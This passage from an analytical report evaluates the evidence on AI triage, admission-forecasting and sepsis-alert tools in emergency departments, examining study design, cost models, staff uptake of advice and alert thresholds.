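Getting the second group to agree more often would not necessarily make them perform like the first. The nurses who agreed often may already have been better at triage, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. A good nurse and a good model will independently choose the same level for most patients. To separate a nurse's skill from the tool's influence, the hospital would need to know each nurse's accuracy before the tool was introduced, or the level the nurse had in mind before seeing the advice. Pressing nurses to agree could also encourage automation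 bias, which a later section covers.

### Did the tool cause the changes?

The study had no control group of departments working without the tool over the same months, so anything else that changed during that time could have contributed to the results.

Season is an obvious possible explanation. The "before" and "after" periods were consecutive and lasted 180 days each, so they always fell in opposite halves of the year. Levin dates the introductions from 19 May 2021 to 4 April 2023. For a department that started on either date, the "before" period ran through the winter and the "after" period through the summer. For the earliest department, the "before" period was also a pandemic winter, when many people avoided hospitals. Winter infections fill wards, so patients board for longer and their stays lengthen. *What if AI ran ER triage?* reports that critically ill patients reached critical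 care more than two hours sooner after the change, but that interval depends heavily on whether intensive care has a free bed.

Taylor and colleagues adjusted for measured differences between the periods, which reduced the fall in length of stay from 19 minutes to 15.6, but they could not account for unmeasured ones. The staggered starts give some protection, since no single event could explain a change in all three departments. They could have given more if the study had used the last department as a control for the first until the last began using the tool.

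The patient numbers are another reason for doubt. Visits that ended in a disposition rose from 81,464 to 89,259, or 9.6%, and Levin attributes the increase to the capacity that shorter stays created. But shortening stays from 311 to 292 minutes lets a department treat only about 6.5% more patients in the same total hours, or about 5.3% using the adjusted figure. These estimates are approximate because they use medians, where averages would be better. The rest of the increase must have had another cause.

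The tool also did not keep many patients from walking out. The figures imply that 1,940 patients left before a disposition in the first period and 1,985 in the second. The additional visits therefore came almost entirely from more people arriving, and it is hard to see why a change in triage would bring in thousands of extra people within six months. Recovery from the pandemic is a simpler explanation for at least part of the rise.

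A companion paper on the same tool, *Enhancing emergency department triage equity with artificial intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), has a similar design. In their systematic review, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) judged the companion paper to be at serious risk of bias because it was an uncontrolled before-and-after study. The same criticism applies to the Yale study.

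Some of the researchers also have financial ties to the Danaher Corporation, which owns Radiometer and funded Levin's economic analysis. Levin and Hinson work for another Danaher company and are entitled to royalties on the technology. Taylor reports research funding from a third Danaher company. These ties are a good reason to want a trial run by people with no stake in the product, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

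The shift of patients from triage level 3 to levels 4 and 5 is almost certainly an effect of the tool, because it is large and is what the tool's rules should produce. The tool plausibly also improved recognition of critical illness, though differences between winter and summer patients could explain some of the improvement. The shorter stay is less certain, and the claim that the tool made room for nearly 8,000 more visits is weak.

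### Why the break-even price is $66.02 or $4.69

Levin estimated that revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million, mainly because there were more visits. Levin then used two models to estimate how much of that the hospitals kept, which depends on the cost of treating one more patient.

Before the tool arrived, an average visit brought in $1,698. Levin assumes that each visit cost $1,600, leaving a margin of $98. In the "hospital management" model, 70% of costs are fixed, because a department needs staff and equipment around the clock however many people come. Supplies and drugs, 20% of costs, rise with the number of patients. The remaining 10% is labour that managers can adjust, such as overtime and contract nurses. The "public policy" model doesn't separate these costs and counts the full $1,600 for every visit.

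If a tool shortens stays by 5% and the department uses the time to treat 105 patients instead of 100, the five extra patients bring in $8,490 in either model.

| | Hospital management | Public policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each extra patient | $320 | $1,600 |
| Cost of five extra patients | $1,600 | $8,000 |
| Gain in margin | $6,890 | $490 |
| Gain divided by 105 visits | About $66 | About $4.70 |

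By Levin's figures, a hospital could pay at most $66.02 or $4.69 per visit for TriageGO without losing money, depending only on the assumed cost of an extra patient. Neither figure is the tool's price.

The first model is more accurate over about a year for a hospital that has patients waiting and staff who can treat a few more of them. It becomes less realistic the longer the increase lasts, because a department that keeps seeing more patients will eventually need more nurses. An insurer or a health ministry has good reason to prefer the second model, because the hospital's extra revenue is a cost to someone else.

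Both prices also assume that shorter stays bring in more patients. Where demand is already met, Levin puts the break-even price at $8.00, which is 5% of the $160 adjustable labour cost of each visit. The hospital saves that $8.00 only if its managers cut overtime and contract shifts by 5%. Under the public policy model, a tool that attracts no extra patients loses money at any price.

Across the three departments, Levin calculates a margin gain of $12.6 million under the first model and $0.9 million under the second. In both totals, Levin attributes every additional visit to the tool, including those that the shorter stays cannot explain. A hospital using the published spreadsheet should therefore enter its own expected increase in visits, and also try zero.

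### KATE and the Kaiser Permanente project

KATE also advises nurses at triage. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that UMass Memorial Health is expanding its use of the tool, and presents it as a way to identify urgent patients early and relieve crowding. The expansion is some evidence that KATE is workable, since a health system is unlikely to expand a tool that its staff find unbearable, but it isn't evidence that patients wait less or that nurses miss fewer emergencies. Health systems often expand a tool because of a contract, a change of leadership or a good first impression, without having measured any benefit.

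A hospital considering KATE should ask the vendor for the same measures that Taylor and colleagues reported for TriageGO: recognition of critically ill patients before and after the tool was introduced, the share of patients at each triage level, and length of stay. It should also ask who collected the data. An accuracy figure from the vendor's own test on past records doesn't show how the advice affects nurses' decisions, because no nurse saw it while triaging those patients.

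Kaiser Permanente's project is at an earlier stage but could produce better evidence. AHRQ describes models based on more than six million emergency visits and a plan to introduce the tool at 21 departments in northern California that differ in size, patients and access to follow-up care. About a quarter of the visits are by children. The team plans to measure how quickly critically ill patients receive care, how well the tool identifies fast-track patients, and how long patients stay.

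Fairness between groups of patients is one of its stated aims. In earlier research, the team found that Black patients had 20% greater odds of mistriage than White patients, and that mistriage also differed by income and gender. The team therefore plans to check the inputs for bias and to favour models that perform well and use the least biased predictors.

If some patients with poor access to care stay at home until they are very ill, while others come early and go home the same day, a model trained to predict admission will learn these patterns as well as the signs of illness. Leaving out race or income does not remove them, since previous visits and medications carry much of the same information. It is safer to compare how often critical illness is missed in each group, both in the model's recommendations and in the triage levels nurses assign after seeing those recommendations.

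With 21 departments, the team could also draw lots to decide which start first. At any point in the rollout, some departments would have the tool and others would not, but all would be going through the same winter. This would remove the main weakness of the Yale study at little extra cost, as long as managers did not let the most eager departments go first.

### Did Infermedica cut the odds of death by 61%?

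The most dramatic claim for AI triage comes from an Istanbul hospital that receives about 3,000 emergency visits a day. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared the ESI and the Manchester system with Infermedica, a commercial program that recommends an urgency category based on answers to questions about symptoms. After 24 hours of training, nurses triaged 6,000 adults with each method over 23 days in late 2024.

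| Measure | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a physician | 15.0 minutes | 25.1 minutes | 34.9 minutes |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients in the "poor" risk group | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Average satisfaction out of 10 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). An interval that narrow requires many deaths, and we can work out roughly how many.

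The standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio can be recovered from its interval:

SE = [ln(0.47) − ln(0.32)] / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.098

For two groups in which most people survive, the square of this number is close to 1/*a* + 1/*b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of deaths. With 6,000 patients in each group and an odds ratio of 0.39, that gives about 150 deaths with Infermedica and 370 (6.2% of the group) with the Manchester system. Adjusting for other factors, as Boğa did, usually widens the interval, so the true counts would, if anything, have to be higher.

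Boğa excluded patients who arrived with unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment, so the remaining patients should have been at lower risk. The Rome data described earlier had no such exclusion, yet only 1.17% of patients died or entered intensive care within 24 hours. A death rate five times that figure, among stable patients who had not yet left the emergency department, is not believable without an explanation.

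The groups were not comparable either. Boğa sorted patients into good, moderate and poor risk by their vital signs and symptoms, intending to use the same definitions for all three methods. Random allocation of 18,000 people should have produced nearly equal shares, yet twice as many were at poor risk in the Manchester group as in the Infermedica group. Either the Manchester patients were sicker on arrival or the triage method influenced the grading, and both would undermine the comparison. The "poor" category also includes patients with severely impaired vital signs, whom the exclusions should have removed.

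Other details are inconsistent or unusual. Two physicians reviewed 300 charts per method for triage errors, but the results list 57, 130 and 162 errors out of 6,000 patients each. The reported error rate for Infermedica is 0.93%, which no whole number of errors among 300 charts can produce. Satisfaction scores run from 8 to 10 for Infermedica, 7 to 9 for the ESI and 6 to 8 for the Manchester system, and each group's standard deviation is almost exactly what would result if a third of the patients had chosen each of the three scores. Real surveys seldom produce scores so narrowly and evenly spread. Each of these patterns may have an innocent explanation, but finding it would require the original data.

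The paper describes the patients as randomized but the study as observational. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after data collection ended. Boğa warns repeatedly that the results do not establish cause, and mentions staff enthusiasm for the new system as one alternative explanation.

Even with perfect data, the waiting times would be hard to interpret. If all three groups queued for the same physicians, patients in one group could be seen sooner only by going ahead of the others. Part of the 20-minute advantage over the Manchester system could then come from delaying the Manchester patients, and that part would disappear once everyone used Infermedica.

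The odds ratio of 0.39 is therefore not a credible estimate of the software's effect, and hospitals should not use it to justify a purchase.

### The pooled evidence

Systematic reviews have had few studies of real-world use to draw on. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* found six studies from 2020 to 2025, each with between 146 and 22,272 patients. The studies covered both voice software for documentation and programs that predict urgency, so an average of their results would mean very little.

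A larger review by Ashour and colleagues, published in October 2026, includes 27 studies of AI triage, remote triage and symptom checkers, but not the Yale study. The only randomized trial among them tested telephone triage in general practice, so it provides no evidence about AI at an emergency department desk.

The main pooled result comes from four studies, published between 2018 and 2021, of models that predict critical illness or deterioration in adults. Their average AUROC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). In each study, the model's AUROC was higher than that of conventional triage, by 0.065 to 0.120.

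The confidence interval describes the average of the studies and is too narrow to predict the result at the next hospital. Ashour and colleagues also calculate a prediction interval of 0.803 to 0.922, the range in which a new setting's result would probably fall. A model at the bottom of that range would be barely better than some of the conventional scales it is meant to improve on, two of which scored 0.796 and 0.797. The reviewers also rated 14 prediction studies for bias. Only one was at low risk, while six were at high risk and seven were unclear, mostly because of how their developers had analysed and validated the models.

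To show what such models might mean in practice, Ashour and colleagues projected the errors in 10,000 visits. A missed case is a critically ill patient whom triage does not flag, and a false escalation is a flag for someone who did not need it. If a share *p* of patients is critically ill:

missed cases = 10,000 × *p* × (1 − sensitivity)

false escalations = 10,000 × (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

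Sensitivity is the share of critically ill patients whom triage flags, and specificity is the share of other patients whom it does not flag. If 2.5% of 10,000 patients are critically ill, raising sensitivity by five percentage points prevents 12.5 missed cases. Lowering specificity by half a percentage point adds about 49 false escalations, because patients who are not critically ill outnumber those who are by 39 to 1.

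Across the scenarios, AI triage led to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 patients. A department with 240 arrivals a day sees that many patients in about six weeks. It would catch one more critically ill patient every one to four days, and each day it would have to find a bed or a physician for one to three more people who could have waited. Many charge nurses would probably accept that on an ordinary day, but less readily when patients are already lying in the corridor.

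The projection assumes that staff act on every flag without ignoring anyone else, which the Yale nurses did not do. Their recognition of critically ill patients improved by 4.3 percentage points. If 2.5% of patients were critically ill, that would mean about 11 fewer missed cases per 10,000 visits, just below the projected range. But the nurses also put a smaller share of patients in the top two triage levels, so the extra false escalations may not be inevitable.

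Ashour and colleagues also projected savings, but these follow largely from their assumption that a missed case costs more than a false escalation. In one scenario, the tool prevents 38 missed cases but adds 45 false escalations, so it saves money once a missed case costs 1.2 times as much as a false escalation. In another, it prevents 12 but adds 120, so a missed case has to cost more than ten times as much.

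## Why do accurate tools go unused?

The projections by Ashour and colleagues assume that staff act on every flag, but often they don't. Sometimes staff seldom open the tool, as happened with PE Dx even though physicians liked it, and sometimes they read the advice but don't change what they do. Both problems occurred in Dutch emergency departments with accurate models, while ambulance dispatchers in Sweden usually followed a less accurate one.

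### One changed plan in 644

The MARS-ED trial at Maastricht University Medical Center+ in the Netherlands tested RISKINDEX, a machine learning score from 0 to 100 for a patient's risk of dying within 31 days. The software calculates the score from age, sex and at least four routine laboratory tests from the first two hours of the visit.

*Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes how an internal medicine physician first assessed the patient fully. The research team then asked how concerned the physician was, how ill the patient seemed and whether the patient's death within 31 days would surprise the physician. For half of the patients, the team also showed the physician the score, beside the average risk for people of the same age and sex, and asked whether the physician wanted to change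 the treatment plan. Possible changes included further tests, admission or discharge, intensive care and limits on treatment.

ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) covers 1,303 patients, 90 of whom (6.9%) died within 31 days. The score had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the physicians' severity ratings, 0.74 for their concern and 0.73 for the surprise question. Three established scores, including one for early warning and one for intensive care, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75.

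Physicians changed the plan for one of the 644 patients whose score they saw. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each.

The sample was large enough to rule out all but a very small effect on the plans. With one change in 644, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.9%, still below the 2-point difference that van Dam and colleagues designed the trial to detect.

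Physicians said the score was higher than they expected for 26.6% of patients and lower for 24.6%, or about 330 people in all, so it did not just repeat what they already knew. Yet the unexpected scores almost never led them to change the plan. Some of the differences may have been too small to matter, since a 3% risk instead of an expected 1% is hardly a reason to keep someone in hospital. Physicians may also have doubted the score. In a subgroup who rated its added value, the median rating was 2, which ReachMD describes as low.

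The trial may understate how much the score could help when the emergency department is crowded. The researchers expected to miss patients at those times because nobody could complete the questionnaires, and rushed physicians are probably the most likely to overlook a dangerous illness. Physicians in both groups also had to answer questions about each patient's risk, which may have made them think about it more than usual.

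### The Leiden dashboard

Leiden University Medical Center, which has about 23,000 emergency visits a year, gave its staff software that predicts whether a patient will be admitted to the hospital. *From prediction to practice* (Raven, de Hond and colleagues, 2026) describes the first four months. The software made its first estimate soon after a patient arrived, updated it every five minutes and showed it on a web dashboard. Physicians, nurses and specialists shaped the design in three focus groups, and the hospital offered presentations, posters and hands-on help.

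The model stayed accurate, but staff made little use of it. Of the 25 who answered a survey, about half rarely used the dashboard and 17%, only about four people, never used it. Staff who answer a survey about a tool are probably more interested in it than those who don't, so actual use may have been lower.

One obstacle was that staff had to open the dashboard separately from the EMR at the start of each shift. A bigger one was that they could do little with the forecast. If the dashboard showed an 85% chance of admission for the 67-year-old woman with chest discomfort, her nurse could plan ahead a little but had no authority to admit her, and the hospital had no central bed coordinator with the power to act on the forecast.

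Her physician can admit her, but only with the agreement of the specialty that will receive her. Physicians in Leiden often waited for test results, a specialist's agreement or a supervisor's opinion, and the forecast did not replace any of these. A cardiologist will want the woman's troponin result before accepting her, whatever the dashboard shows. Even a faster decision might not have got her out of the department sooner, because the wards were often slow to take patients.

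Clinicians had asked for no extra decision rules, so the project team deliberately did not link the forecast to any action. The study's entry in Onderzoek met Mensen, a Dutch register of medical research, describes the intervention as information without any linked change in care and names length of stay as the main outcome. The share of patients who stayed longer than four hours rose from 19.8% before the forecast to 26.1% with it, but the two periods had different mixes of patients, and an adjusted analysis found no significant link with the tool. Staff used the tool so little that it can hardly have caused a change in either direction. After four months, fewer staff thought that such a dashboard could support their daily work.

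### A forecast with an action attached

Another Dutch hospital, St. Antonius, did tell staff what to do with a similar forecast. *Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department* (Van Der Haas, 2026) first tested the model on past visits, where it had an AUROC of 0.89. Clinicians took a median of 131 minutes to decide to admit a patient. The model's estimated probability of admission passed 50% after a median of 20 minutes for the admitted patients it identified correctly. The difference is a potential saving of 111 minutes per patient, though Van Der Haas warned that it would probably be smaller in practice.

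In the live pilot, staff were supposed to notify the admission coordinator once the estimate passed 50%, so the coordinator could prepare a bed. ICT&health's *SEH AI-opnamevoorspeller krijgt vervolg, ondanks beperkte tijdswinst*, a news report from October 2026, puts the time saved at about five minutes, half what the developers had hoped for. This saving is not directly comparable with the 111 minutes, which come from an earlier decision, because the pilot aimed to shorten the wait between that decision and the move to a ward.

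Marleen Vreeburg, an emergency physician at the hospital, says her colleagues hesitate to request a bed that the patient may turn out not to need, even though such a request does little harm. A short calculation shows how this can defeat an accurate forecast. Let *p* be the probability of admission, *B* the benefit of an early request for a patient who is admitted, and *H* the harm of a request for one who is not. An early request is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means:

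*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

A 50% threshold for requesting a bed assumes that an unnecessary request does as much harm as an early request does good. The hospital's coordinators thought unnecessary requests had minimal impact. If the harm is a fifth of the benefit, staff should request a bed at any probability above 17%. But a physician who dreads cancelling a bed might feel that the harm is three times the benefit and wait for 75%. This physician could completely believe an estimate of 60% and still not request a bed.

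The hesitation is understandable. Van Der Haas also ran the model on 47,307 later visits without letting it withdraw a prediction of admission. Of the patients it predicted would be admitted, 32% were not.

Physicians may also learn little from the forecast. Orders for tests such as blood counts and blood cultures influenced the model's estimate most. A physician who orders blood cultures already suspects a serious infection, so the forecast partly reflects that suspicion. In the most urgent triage category, 97% of patients were admitted, and assuming that everyone needed a bed was slightly more accurate than using the model. The bed coordinator, who hasn't seen the patients, has more to gain from the forecast.

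Triage nurses can also make fairly good forecasts unaided. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarises a study of 46,912 visits to six emergency departments in the Mount Sinai system in New York. Nurses' predictions of whether a patient would be admitted were correct in 81.6% of cases, and a model's were correct in 85.4%. A hospital that wants to warn its bed managers early could get much of the benefit by asking triage nurses whether they expect each patient to be admitted.

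### Advice at the moment of choice

In Sweden's MADLAD trial, staff did act on the advice. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which took place at two dispatch centres, in Uppsala and Västmanland, that together serve about 499,000 people. At busy times, dispatchers there may have to choose which of several waiting patients gets the next free ambulance. The trial included only adults whom a dispatch nurse had already judged not to need lights and sirens.

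When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the usual dispatch screen and pressed a button. The software calculated a risk score for each patient from the nurse's recorded answers and typed notes, the patient's age and other details. It then randomly either hid the result or showed it as a coloured mark beside the patient with the highest score. The dispatcher still discussed the patients with the nurses who had taken the calls, and could choose any patient.

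| Measure | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Situations analysed | 585 | 660 |
| Ambulance went to the patient with the highest risk score | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Ambulance went to the patient who proved most ill | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

The researchers used the National Early Warning Score, calculated mostly from the ambulance crew's first measurements, to decide who had been most ill. They counted ties as correct. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, so dispatchers beat chance by 6.8 percentage points on their own and by 12.6 with the advice.

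The second row of the table is much stronger evidence than the third. A 27-point difference in whom dispatchers chose is far too large to be due to chance. But changing 27 decisions in every 100 made only about six more of them correct, because the model is often wrong too. Dispatchers who followed every mark would have been right 72.2% of the time. The faster dispatch is promising, but it comes from an unplanned analysis.

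### How firm is the Swedish result?

The improvement in correct choices is only just statistically significant (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). From a starting rate of 62.5%, that interval ranges from no benefit to a gain of about 11 percentage points.

Some patients also lacked a full set of vital signs. The researchers filled the gaps with plausible, partly random values, repeated this ten times and pooled the results. Spangler and colleagues report that changing the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, can move the p-value to either side of the usual 0.05 limit, so a p-value of 0.047 should be interpreted in much the same way as one of 0.053. The tool probably improved the choices a little, and a larger trial could show how much.

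The researchers planned to analyse 1,500 situations but analysed only 1,245, because they needed to include the study in a doctoral thesis. Stopping early for that reason made the estimate less precise but didn't bias it in the tool's favour, as stopping because the results looked good would have.

The uneven groups are more of a concern. Before exclusions, the software had shown the advice 969 times and hidden it 876 times. A fair draw would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. Dispatchers may have tried again when they got no advice. Repeating a comparison with the same patients gave the same assignment, but adding another patient started a new draw. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons, nearly all because the dispatcher ran another one with some of the same patients before sending anyone an ambulance. The advice had been hidden in 200 of the 350.

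Patients in the two groups were similar in age and sex, so any bias is probably small, but it could matter if dispatchers tried again mainly when they found the choice difficult. Their repeated attempts also suggest that they wanted the advice.

### Red and orange marks

The mark was red when the model's confidence was high and orange when it was low. The researchers set the cut-off so that about half of the comparisons would fall into each group.

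| Colour | Dispatchers followed the mark | Marked patient proved most ill |
|---|---|---|
| Red (high confidence) | 81.7% | 78.5% |
| Orange (low confidence) | 80.3% | 67.4% |

Red marks were right considerably more often than orange ones, but dispatchers followed both about equally. They might have ignored the difference because an orange mark still singled out one patient, and both colours usually signal a warning. A hospital that uses similar marks could leave them out when the tool's confidence is low.

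Hiding the orange marks from dispatchers might reduce accuracy only slightly. Spangler and colleagues estimate that following every red mark and keeping the dispatchers' actual choices for the orange ones would have been right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as following every mark. However, the dispatchers made those choices after seeing the orange marks, so they might have done worse without them.

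### Which explanation fits?

Accuracy doesn't explain the difference in use. The Swedish model changed far more decisions than the Maastricht model, even though its AUROCs for the four outcomes it predicted were 0.583 to 0.746, well below the 0.84 in Maastricht. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ and patients who have all been judged low priority are harder to rank. The three deployments also differed in several other ways that could explain the difference in use.

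| Possible explanation | MARS-ED | Leiden | MADLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After a preliminary plan | Throughout the visit | As an ambulance became free |
| Location | Research team showed the score | Separate dashboard | Usual dispatch screen |
| Action | None recommended | None attached | Send the ambulance to this patient |
| Authority | Physician could change the plan | Nurses had none, physicians shared it | Dispatcher decided after talking to nurses |
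| Bearing on the decision | Indirect: death within 31 days | Direct, but staff wanted other evidence | Direct: who is more urgent |

Location cannot explain the Maastricht result, because the research team brought the score to the physician. Lack of authority cannot explain it either, because the physicians could change their own plans. Both may have mattered in Leiden, but the dashboard there was also not linked to any specific action, and a survey of 25 people cannot separate the effects of the three problems. Moving the forecast into the EMR would have saved staff a step, but it would not have given the nurses any more authority to act on it.

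The late timing of the advice probably helps explain why it so rarely changed decisions in Maastricht. The veterinary radiologists described earlier also rarely changed a diagnosis they had already entered. But late advice can change decisions. In the trial of AI help with diagnosis, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion after forming their own scored 7 points higher than those who used conventional resources. Timing alone therefore seems unlikely to have reduced the changes to one in 644. In Leiden, the forecast came early enough, but physicians were not ready to act on it.

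The most likely explanation for the Maastricht result is that knowing a patient's risk of death within 31 days seldom changes which treatment they need. Across the trial, 62.5% of patients were admitted, for reasons that neither a high nor a low score would change. If the woman with chest discomfort needs heart monitoring overnight, she needs it whether her risk of dying within a month is 3% or 12%. The score could matter more for patients about to go home, or when discussing the limits of treatment, but physicians hardly used it in these cases either.

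*Barriers and Opportunities Regarding Implementation of a Machine Learning-Based Acute Heart Failure* (Sax, Sturmer and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eight emergency physicians and a survey of 67 at Kaiser Permanente, done before a heart failure score was introduced there. One physician said of decision support, "Unless it's helping with a disposition or management step, I don't use it." Another didn't want an alert until the necessary blood results were back. The physicians most wanted help with patients in the middle of the risk range, since they felt they already knew who needed intensive care and who could go home.

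Tools linked to a specific action have had some encouraging results. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, describes software that flags patients who will need an ECG within two hours of triage. Staff ordered ECGs earlier and missed fewer of them. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of alerts on hospital wards that called the rapid response team automatically. Fewer inpatients died after the alerts were introduced, although this association does not prove that the alerts were the cause. An action helps little if staff are reluctant to take it, as the five minutes saved at St. Antonius illustrate.

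MADLAD cannot show which of its advantages mattered, because it had all of them at once. The researchers randomized whether dispatchers saw the advice. They did not test whether it worked better on the dispatch screen than on a separate one, or as a marked patient than as a bare percentage. The 80.9% covers only situations in which the dispatcher had asked for a comparison. Dispatchers entered 4,207 patients into comparisons during the trial, while 12,650 potentially eligible patients waited more than half an hour for an ambulance. Dispatchers may have had good reasons to leave out many of the others, such as their distance from the ambulance, but the 80.9% still measures how often dispatchers followed the advice rather than how often they sought it, which the Leiden survey covered.

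Advice can fail even when it appears on the right screen at the right time. Spangler and colleagues cite an earlier Danish trial in which software alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests during emergency calls. The alerts had no measurable effect, which the Danish researchers attributed to dispatchers not following them. One possible reason the Swedish trial went differently is that a dispatcher questioning a caller about a collapse forms a strong impression of what is wrong. The Swedish dispatchers may have had less reason to resist a suggestion, because they had to choose between patients who all seemed fairly stable and their unaided choices were only slightly better than chance.

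The Maastricht researchers could separate timing from relevance by showing RISKINDEX to some physicians before they make a plan and to others afterwards. Before buying a forecasting tool, a hospital can simply ask its nurses, physicians and bed managers what they would do differently for a patient at 20% and one at 80%. If they would do the same for both, or would need someone else's permission to do anything, displaying the number better is unlikely to help.

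## When is an alert worth the interruption?

A deterioration alert appears without being requested, often while the nurse or physician is busy with someone else, whereas the Swedish dispatchers pressed a button to get advice. An interruptive alert stops the user's task until they answer or dismiss it, while a passive display shows the advice on a screen already in use and requires no response. Interruptions take time and may lead to prescribing errors, so an interruptive alert has to be right often enough, about something urgent enough, to justify the interruption. Most of the evidence concerns sepsis, because treating it early can save lives and many hospitals already use alerts for it.

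### What a threshold does to 200 visits

Suppose a department sees 200 patients a day and four of them (2%) have a dangerous condition. An alert with a sensitivity of 80% flags an average of 3.2 of the four. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 10% of the other 196 patients, an average of 19.6. Staff get about 23 alerts a day, about 3 of them correct, which is a positive predictive value of 14%.

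The value is low mainly because the condition is rare. If 10% of patients had it, the same alert would be right 47% of the time. A model that works well in intensive care can therefore produce mostly false alarms in an emergency department.

The hospital can change the balance by moving the threshold. The middle row of the table repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures. The high threshold has the sensitivity and specificity that Wong, Currey and colleagues measured for a sepsis model at MetroHealth in Cleveland (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

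| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Missed patients a day | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% | 42.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 8% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 22.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 14% |
| High | 60% | 96% | 10.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 23% |

Raising the threshold from low to middle removes 20 alerts a day, of which only one in 50 was correct. Raising it again to high removes another 12.6, of which about one in 16 was correct. A hospital deciding whether to raise the threshold should look at these borderline alerts, which are correct less often than the average alert. Many charge nurses would gladly accept losing one correct warning to avoid 50 alerts, but losing one to avoid 16 is harder to justify if the missed patient has sepsis.

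### Repeat alerts

A model that keeps recalculating can flag the same patient many times. The sepsis model that Wong and colleagues studied recalculates its score every 15 minutes. If each of the 23 flagged patients stayed above the threshold for three hours and every score triggered an alert, staff would get about 275 alerts a day. Suppressing repeats for eight hours after the first alert would bring the number back to 23, one for each patient.

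Suppression can hide a real change, though. Suppose the 67-year-old woman with chest discomfort triggers a sepsis alert at 14:10, and her nurse finds no sign of infection and dismisses it. If her blood pressure falls at 16:00, the software will not alert her nurse again until 22:10. It would be safer to end the suppression early when the score rises well above its earlier value or a vital sign becomes newly abnormal.

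Repeated alerts also affect how accurate an alert appears. At the four US health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues, 13% to 26% of the patients whom the model flagged developed sepsis during their stay. But when the researchers counted every score above the threshold separately, only 2% to 4% were followed by sepsis within four hours. Buyers need to know which of these figures a vendor is quoting, because a nurse who receives every repeat will see a rate closer to the lower one.

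### Alert fatigue and overrides

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that were wrong, irrelevant or repeated. Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chairs the Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that many sepsis programs have such a high false-alert rate that staff dismiss the alerts without acknowledging them.

The usual measure is the override rate, the share of alerts whose advice staff do not follow. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest emergency department figures, from 18 months of prescribing at a hospital in Seoul. Physicians received 102,887 medication alerts, about 14 for every 100 orders, and overrode 63.8% of them. They overrode 57% of alerts for the most urgent patients and 69% for the least urgent. The rate was 86% for patients with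 cuts and 52% for allergy alerts. Residents overrode more alerts than senior physicians, so experience does not explain the overrides.

The Seoul alerts appeared as a line of text within the order and did not interrupt the physician. An algorithm counted an override whenever the physician completed the order without making the relevant change. Some physicians may have considered the warning and rejected it, while others may never have noticed it.

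An override is justified if the alert is wrong or does not apply to the patient; otherwise, it is a missed warning. Yoo and colleagues did not separate justified overrides from missed warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies that did, found override rates of 46% to 96%, with 29% to 100% of the overrides judged appropriate. The studies were not specific to emergency departments. For dose alerts, the appropriate share ranged from 44% to 89%. If that range also applied to the 43,873 dose alerts that the Seoul physicians overrode, they missed between 9 and 45 valid warnings a day.

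A high override rate can even be ideal. In the example of 23 alerts a day, staff who respond perfectly will override the 19.6 false ones, or 86%. Staff who dismiss 86% of alerts without reading them will have the same override rate, but they will dismiss the alerts for almost three of the four sick patients, and the model often misses the fourth. To tell the two groups apart, someone has to check a sample of overridden alerts against the patients' charts.

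### Sepsis alerts before 2025

Older sepsis alerts apply fixed criteria, such as two abnormal results among temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. Many patients without sepsis meet these criteria. Machine learning models can also use trends and history. Brad Goettl told Hagland about a heart rate that rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours, where a simple alarm might go off only at 125.

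Epic Systems, a large US supplier of EMRs, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In tests by outside researchers, its AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A team at the University of Michigan found that the model performed far worse there than Epic had reported. One likely flaw was its use of antibiotics as an input. Like the blood culture orders in the St. Antonius forecast, antibiotics reflect what the physician already suspects, so the alert could come too late to help.

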